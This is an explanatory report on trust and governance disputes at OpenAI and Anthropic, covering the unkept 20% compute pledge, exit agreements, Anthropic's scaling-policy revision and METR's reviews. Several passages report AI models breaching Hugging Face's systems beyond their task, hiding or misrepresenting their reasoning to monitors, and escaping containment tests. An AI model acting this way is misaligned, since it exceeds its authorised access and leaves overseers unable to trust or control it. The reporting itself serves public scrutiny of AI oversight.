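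The wording left a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI set no schedule, didn't explain how it would measure the 20%, and named nobody to check it. The 20% applied only to computing power "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could arguably count the computing power they used too.

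According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned which of several schedules the company meant. The table shows what the company would have owed under the three schedules the source mentioned, assuming for illustration that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year and that delivery was steady within each year.

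| Schedule | Owed by mid-May 2024 | Owed by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 16.7 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 4.2 units | 20 units |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 0.8 units | 20 units |

The most generous schedule would have given the researchers about 20 times as much in the first ten months as the least generous one.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It had to compete for chips within OpenAI's ordinary budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals and that Murati took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

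Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better chips for profitable work. A share of 1% or 2% would be a flagrant breach under the first schedule in the table but might be on time under the last. However, OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, so it is very unlikely that it was saving most of the team's computing power for the fourth year.

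Leike resigned the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

In reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to focus on testing models under development rather than on theoretical ways of making much more powerful ones safe. That is a defensible research strategy, and a company may change its strategy. But if the change affects a public pledge, the company should announce it, and explain what it will do instead, before the people relying on the pledge resign.

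Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. If it did get worse, executives may have lost trust in the team because Sutskever, its co-leader, had voted to dismiss Altman. Kahn's sources gave a more ordinary explanation, that Sutskever had stopped working at the company and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. In that case, the team's share of computing power had depended on his standing with his colleagues and very little on the pledge.

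### From a shortage of chips to a question of honesty

OpenAI's promise of computing power had no schedule, so the company could say at any time before July 2027 that it still intended to deliver. If it had promised 5% each year, the researchers could have pointed to a missed target in July 2024, and the executives could have acknowledged and explained it. A refused request for chips usually has an innocent explanation, such as a product launch that needs them this month or a plan to give the researchers more next year. The researchers could therefore judge the pledge only by guessing whether the executives had ever meant to keep it, and the dispute shifted from chips to the executives' sincerity.

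An independent auditor would also have helped honest executives. If OpenAI was giving computing power to alignment research in other teams, an auditor with access to the records could have added it up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, recommends a "trust but verify" approach that includes independent checks on companies' safety claims. The 20% pledge would have been easy to check because a company already tracks its computing power for its own budget.

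There is little evidence on whether OpenAI meant the pledge. Leike reportedly complained to Murati about the missing computing power, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. He has since described the pledge as "a pretty effective retention tool". If the executives who announced it knew it was unrealistic, this was an integrity violation, because researchers relied on the pledge when they joined or stayed. If the executives realized this only later, it was a competence violation followed by a failure to admit it. Murati's reported remark doesn't establish what each executive knew in July 2023.

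### The price of criticising OpenAI

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that vested, or became theirs, over time. Vox reported that the exit agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage of the Vox report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

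Documents that former employees gave Vox show how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign its exit agreements. In two cases, staff had seven days to sign, and when one asked for another week to review the papers, a representative insisted on the deadline. Another employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then warned him that he might be unable to take part in future share sales. Because the company was private, employees could generally sell shares only when it arranged a sale, so exclusion could have left him with shares he couldn't sell.

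OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That affects how much the exit agreements harmed individuals, but matters much less for oversight, because the threat alone could keep people quiet. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel it over a critical interview. The expected loss from giving the interview is $100,000, so most people would stay quiet even if the company never intended to act. Fear of retaliation also kept people quiet at Boeing.

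The agreements also made it harder for anyone to learn about the missing computing power. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. People who have resigned are usually among the most useful witnesses to a problem inside a company because managers can no longer punish them at work, but the agreements gave OpenAI's former employees reason to fear losing their equity if they spoke.

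### What Altman knew

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that the company should never have had the provision and that he had not known about it but should have. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him.

Four days later Vox published some of the documents. Gizmodo reported that they suggested Altman did know. The strongest evidence is that on 10 April 2023 Altman signed the founding paperwork of the holding company that managed employees' equity. The paperwork gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity. Other executives signed documents that departing employees received. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, signed one that plainly required a former employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Brad Lightcap,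 the chief operating officer, signed the agreement that banned criticism.

Altman's signature makes him responsible for those powers, but it doesn't prove he knew about them. Chief executives sign many long legal documents, and some don't read them closely. He might also have known that the holding company could cancel equity without knowing that staff were using this to silence people. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the paperwork without his knowledge and received no direct answer. Even if he told the truth, he had failed to notice that documents he signed made his employees' pay insecure.

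Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month before the news broke. So some people at OpenAI knew about the problem in April, but the company released its former employees only after Vox reported the provision.

In his apology, Altman admitted he had been careless but said he had not known what was happening. Both an honest executive and a dishonest one would have had reason to give that answer, and the same is true of his later testimony about the board.

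On 22 May Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI made no commitment to Vox about share sales, saying only that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change.

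### Why OpenAI could reverse the exit terms in six days

OpenAI could undo the threat to employees' equity by sending a letter. If it had never cancelled anyone's equity, as it said, it had nothing to give back and gave up only the power to cancel it. Unlike Altman's apology, the letter was a substantive response, because a former employee could keep it and show it to a court.

Keeping the computing pledge would have required much more of OpenAI. The company would have had to take chips away from other teams for years, including some that were building the products that paid for the chips. By May 2024, some of the loss was also permanent. OpenAI could still have offered the researchers more chips, but the researchers had already dropped some of their more ambitious ideas, and their team's two leaders had left.

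The two groups harmed also had very different bargaining power. The exit terms threatened everyone at OpenAI who owned equity, including engineers with no interest in AI safety. Six months earlier, most of the staff had threatened to resign, which helped defeat the board. The Superalignment team, which had been promised the computing power, had only about 25 people when it closed, and the rest of the staff may have welcomed the chips it did not get.

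It was also easier to check whether OpenAI had fixed the exit terms, because journalists could compare the old papers with the new letter line by line. Nobody outside the company could see how it allocated its chips, so if OpenAI had started keeping the pledge the next week, former researchers would have had to take its word for it.

Another promise would probably have achieved little, because researchers who thought the 20% pledge was insincere were like the players in the trust game whose partner had lied to them. In the experiment by Bottom and colleagues, a small payment worked about as well as a larger one, so OpenAI might have done better to hand over a modest number of chips immediately and publish the figure every quarter. But the students in that experiment were playing for a few dollars, and researchers who think their work could prevent a catastrophe may care a great deal about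 the amount.

### Warnings from people who still couldn't say much

In June 2024 a group of AI company insiders published an open letter called "A Right to Warn". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, helped organise it. He had told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", and he accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AI as capable as people. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the accusations in the accompanying press coverage lacked detail. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

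According to the letter, the signatories could not give more detail because their agreements with their employers still prevented it. In May, OpenAI had released former staff from a ban on criticizing the company. A duty of confidentiality is much harder to remove altogether, because a company has good reasons to protect its research and its customers' data. A former employee may therefore be free to call a company reckless but unable to reveal the evidence, such as a test result, needed to persuade anyone.

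Kokotajlo's complaint has looked stronger since Rosie Campbell testified about Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India. A director who dismissed the 2024 letter because it contained little evidence would have missed a lead that they could have confirmed by asking staff a few questions.

### A committee that can delay a release

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts. Its members were four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five employees who led the company's safety, security and research work. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review safeguards on his own decisions, and the employees were reviewing their own departments.

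The committee's recommendations led OpenAI to replace this arrangement. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, described an independent committee of four directors: Zico Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Altman and the employees were no longer members. The committee would approve OpenAI's safety framework, hear regularly from the safety teams and, "along with the full board", have authority to delay a release. All four members still sat on that board with Altman, and OpenAI did not make clear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors didn't.

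D'Angelo, a member of the committee, had heard the complaints against Altman in 2023. Regular contact with safety staff also gave the committee a source of information other than management. But the power to delay models would not have solved Leike's problem, because stopping a launch does not give researchers chips.

### Conditions with dates and someone to enforce them

To restructure in October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, so they could demand commitments that Leike's team had lacked the leverage to demand. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware announced its own terms the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in total. In its view, the most important one requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders'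 financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

Several of these terms are far more precise than the computing pledge. The Delaware Department of Justice gave OpenAI one year to ensure that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee, about seven weeks before the deadline. The attorneys general also obtained regular meetings with directors and senior staff, and advance notice of significant changes in governance. If OpenAI misses a deadline, officials who neither work for the company nor own its shares can notice and act.

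The agreements also strengthened the committee. Kolter said they confirmed its authority to delay or block releases, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. UNB also reported that California's memorandum names only him and the attorney general. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the four-person committee's remit ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

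The rule about considering only the mission will be much harder to enforce than the deadline. Directors who let a profitable model go ahead can always say they thought it was good for humanity. The nonprofit that appoints them also owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. CalMatters asked OpenAI for more detail on what would protect the nonprofit's independence and received no answer.

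### Later closures and promises

According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that OpenAI ended its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI, and offered the staff other jobs. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

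Kolter testified in May 2026 that other teams at OpenAI were continuing some of the research of the closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and that about 200 people at the company worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026). That is eight times the size of the Superalignment team when it closed, although the 200 include people who write rules for chatbots and investigate misuse. Headcount also doesn't measure how much computing power the researchers get, which was Leike's complaint. A closed team no longer has a leader who can tell the directors that it isn't getting what the company promised.

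OpenAI has kept at least one written commitment even though doing so delayed its work. In August 2026 it slowed development of its Astra model because its tests couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Its preparedness framework required this until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework specified in advance which test results would trigger which actions, so staff had a rule to point to. Outsiders still had to trust OpenAI for the facts because it ran and interpreted the tests itself.

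Altman made another promise resembling the 20% pledge when he said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate OpenAI's safety. The pilot programme announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI may widen the access after the pilot. But employees at any company have very different levels of access, so the phrase could cover almost anything. Researchers who expected a lot from it may again conclude that Altman never meant it.

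### Who trusted OpenAI again

| Question | Computing pledge | Exit agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost trust in whom? | Leike and members of his team in OpenAI's leadership | Former and current staff in Altman, Kwon and other executives |
| What violation did they allege? | Integrity: putting products before safety and breaking a public promise | Benevolence, for threatening pay that people had earned; integrity, if Altman's claim of ignorance was false |
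| What response followed? | Thanks to Leike, a new research emphasis and the closure of the team | An apology, a written release for most former staff and new exit papers |
| What does later conduct show? | No recovery between Leike and the leadership: he left and the team ended | Former staff criticised OpenAI openly, but this is not evidence that they trusted it |

The release repaired the exit terms by reducing how much former employees had to trust OpenAI. Those with the company's letter did not have to believe that Altman was honest or kind, because OpenAI had given up in writing its power to enforce the terms. People who still held shares continued to depend on OpenAI for a chance to sell them. Many had no alternative, so their patience was not good evidence that they trusted the company. The release still helped oversight because more of the people who knew about problems could now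 talk about them.

Whether OpenAI has kept its computing pledge is harder to settle, because the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could still publish how much of its July 2023 computing power it has used for work on controlling superintelligent AI, regardless of which team did the work, and have the figure independently checked. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His committee could start by asking OpenAI for that figure.

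## Anthropic's changed safety policy and a public resignation, 2026

From 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without safeguards to match the model's dangers, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it openly dropped this unconditional promise and gave its reasons, whereas OpenAI never announced that it was changing its less important pledge of computing power. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The head of Anthropic's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him about the danger.

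### What Anthropic promised before February 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company was supposed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

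Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025, mainly by adding software that blocks dangerous requests and answers about weapons. It had defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined. The promise to pause covered the most dangerous future models, but nobody had written down which safeguards would be enough for them.

### What the revision changed

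Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry list on its own. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list has security research projects, central records of AI development and better testing, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that these will make such a model safe.

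The company kept some commitments to delay, but these depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
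| Every competitor with such a model clearly has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless | None to delay |

The situation in the last row is missing from Anthropic's list, and the company's leaders say it is the one they fear most.

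In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, show the full version to most staff, and publish safety goals and grade its own progress on them. It would also hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it had followed its procedures. Directors and employees would learn more about the risks, but fewer findings would automatically stop a model.

Anthropic has kept changing the rules. It lists further versions from 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Frequent revision may improve the rules, but it also makes it harder for an employee to know which rule applied on the day of a decision.

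### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the revision. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second was that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had called its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

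These reasons are all tied to competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

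Anthropic also said it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply. That would have drawn less criticism but been worse for oversight, because directors would have trusted a safeguard that no longer did anything.

### A broken promise or a change of mind

Press coverage treated the revision as a retreat. TIME wrote that Anthropic was dropping the policy's central commitment, and Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause. The best argument for calling this a broken promise is that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would harm the company. By Anthropic's own account, it had met the third level's requirements at a reasonable cost, so even a company that would abandon the pledge under pressure would have kept it in 2025. The fourth level might have tested whether Anthropic would keep the pledge under pressure,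 but Anthropic revised it before reaching that level.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the company by arguing that it had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post also concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to a policy it couldn't later weaken.

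Whether a revision is dishonest depends partly on its timing. Anthropic announced its change before acting against the old promise, which gave people a chance to object or leave. OpenAI's researchers had to infer that the company's pledge wasn't being kept when the company refused their requests for chips.

It also depends on whether the company learned something new. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would be or how American politics would change. But it knew it had competitors, and it says it recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were necessary. People who relied on the pledge could reasonably complain that Anthropic should have stated this condition as prominently as the promise.

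On this evidence, the revision looks more like an open change of mind than a deception. It can still count as an integrity violation for people who reject the principle behind it. Someone who joined Anthropic because it would stop alone if necessary could believe the announcement and still trust the company less, because its leaders no longer hold that principle.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his central charge: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't understood how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor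 would be as responsible.

He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. In an interview reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force the company to cut corners or skip steps in oversight in the future. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and could help people justify pressing ahead.

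Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He was well placed to hear how colleagues justified the race, but would have had difficulty knowing whether a safety review had missed something. His statement that he saw no corners cut is therefore weak evidence that none were.

He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but not his forecasts more accurate. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he criticised the company at least as severely as he did Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI's old exit agreements, Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

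Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team and resigned earlier, came closer to alleging that the company's conduct did not match its words. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to The American Bazaar. Sharma knew more about safety work than Coxon did, but in that sentence he named no incident that a director could investigate.

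People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). His post reached far more people, with more than 115 million views within about a day. His colleagues' replies were also unusual.

### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

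Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour.

Neither man endorsed everything Coxon had said. Hubinger agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan, but his remark that Anthropic was trying its best is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was acting irresponsibly.

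Their openness is good evidence that Anthropic accepts candour from its staff, at least from senior researchers. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so it had a strong reason to want them quiet. Press reports in late November still described Hubinger as the head of alignment science. At Google, Gebru lost her job after a dispute over a paper that made much milder claims about the company's technology.

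### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed his change of mind to two other developments. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while pursuing a task that didn't require it. He feared that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

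Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever others did. The other two steps needed other companies or governments to agree, and in November he outlined legislation to help.

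This fits the February policy better than it might seem, because in both Anthropic promised openness regardless of what its competitors did, but made slowing down depend partly on their actions.

### Agreeing about the danger but not the conduct

Anthropic's leaders and Coxon largely agreed that AI could kill everyone, that nobody knew how to control much more capable systems, and that competition was pushing companies to go faster. They disagreed about whether Anthropic should carry on, whereas the two sides in the disputes over Gebru's paper and Altman's dismissal disagreed about what had happened.

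An executive and a researcher can agree about the risks and still make opposite choices, without either of them lying or misreading the evidence. As an invented example, suppose everyone at Anthropic thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if all the companies keep racing, 12% if only Anthropic stops, and 4% if they all slow down. An executive who can only decide what Anthropic does will compare 10% with 12%, carry on, and ask governments to arrange a general slowdown. A researcher in Coxon's position may compare 10% with 4%, refuse to take part in the race, and hope that resigning publicly makes a general slowdown more likely.

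The executive's conclusion depends heavily on the 12%, which nobody can measure. If the true figure were 9%, Anthropic would reduce the danger by stopping. Its leaders have built their careers and fortunes on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, so they have a reason to overestimate the figure without noticing. Both sides already accept the danger, so more candour about it won't settle the disagreement. It would help more if Anthropic published its argument for the 12% and the evidence that would change its mind.

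The February policy partly requires this. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, its report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision.

### What employees told Axios

Two months after Marks's remark that senior people were the most worried, a report challenged the suggestion that Anthropic's executives and researchers saw the danger in much the same way. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, relied on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain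 in some tests. Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Several employees thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. Better information would help with the first problem but might not help with the second, because executives who put profit first may already understand the risks.

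Mills attributes the complaint about being out of touch to employees of leading AI companies but doesn't say how many worked at Anthropic. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, so two dozen sources can't show what most staff think. The report is still a serious warning, because even an executive who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of extinction may not know that one of the company's own models escaped its test environment last week.

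OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson said, for example, that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow more time for security work. That delay is better evidence than a promise, though Anthropic didn't say how long it lasted. Neither reply addresses whether executives were hearing what researchers knew. A board could test that by asking the people who run the containment tests to present their results directly, then comparing those results with what executives had reported.

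### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the reporting channel

Anthropic has two internal checks that could carry such information past the chief executive. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the February policy, the trust receives every risk report and the internal criticism of it, but normally only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. The trust and the board must approve a report in advance only if a comparison with other companies' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

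This is a useful safeguard against the reasoning in the invented example, because people without shares would have to accept the 12% too. But Anthropic didn't specify who decides when the comparison plays a major role, and executives approve the reports. The trust also has no veto over the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, so the trust's main protection against a weaker policy is its power to choose directors.

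The second check is the anonymous channel for reporting that Anthropic may have broken the policy. Under the February version, staff can choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate, and to tell the board every quarter about all reports, confirmed or not.

Coxon's complaint wouldn't have fitted the channel for reporting violations of Anthropic's policy, because he thought the race itself was irresponsible, and racing doesn't break the policy. Missing one of Anthropic's safety goals isn't necessarily a breach either, because the goals are explicitly not hard commitments. When a company relaxes its rules, fewer worries count as violations, so the quarterly report to the board may become shorter even though staff are more worried. Directors could fix this by letting employees also use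 the channel to argue that the policy is too weak.

### What METR found in the withheld evidence

Outside evaluators can also check what executives report. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers had access to the internal version of the August risk report but not to the company's systems.

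Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. That reassurance is temporary, since Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

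Examples withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the reviewers' conclusion about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The company therefore allowed an embarrassing judgement to appear around the time it was selling shares. But readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a company with a veto has blocked others.

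By then Anthropic had begun to offer better terms. On 15 October, about a month after Amodei's promise, it announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. METR published the first results on 5 November.

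| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with unintended aims | AI speeding up AI research |
| Access | Internal risk report only | Internal risk report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of non-public information |
| What it redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's view of the risk in July | Probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

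METR's greater access also gave it more information that it couldn't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate reason for redactions, and a company worried about a race ought to care about it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence, so readers knew roughly how much they were taking on trust.

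The finding about the threshold comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It supports Anthropic's complaint that such thresholds are ambiguous, but also shows why the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has crossed one.

The METR reviews also show a limit to September's candour. Hubinger's 10% figure applied to AI in general, not to a specific faulty model or failed test. The Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that sceptics see such talk as a way for companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Anthropic gains no such benefit from admitting that its own monitoring is weak, and the public knew less than METR about those weaknesses.

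### Whose trust changed

Coxon lost trust in the leaders of both companies. He mostly accused Anthropic of an integrity violation that involved no lie, since he understood its leaders' reasoning and rejected it. The phrase "gambling with our lives" also alleges a benevolence violation against everyone else. Critics of the February revision allege an integrity violation too, and some would add that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was. The employees in Mills's report allege both poor knowledge and a preference for profit. No published account reports Anthropic's executives accusing Coxon of breaking their trust, whereas OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same year over how they had handled information.

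Anthropic's responses were more substantial than an apology. The embedded evaluators partly constrain what it can do in the future, though it adopted the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it. Amodei's promise was easy to verify, and METR staff had their access within five weeks.

Coxon's trust did not recover, because he left the industry. Hubinger and Marks were apparently still willing to work for leaders whose plan they considered incomplete, which could reflect trust or the same fear of less careful competitors that Marks had described. Mowshowitz (2026), an independent critic, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. Someone with that view might trust Anthropic to report a danger but doubt that it would stop.

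Anthropic's conduct since September supports this distinction. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. This didn't break a promise, because Amodei had never offered to slow down alone. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reported that he went further after the company's stock market debut, saying it would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control. He didn't say how confident it would have to be, so an employee who thinks Anthropic has broken this promise will have trouble proving it.

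## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

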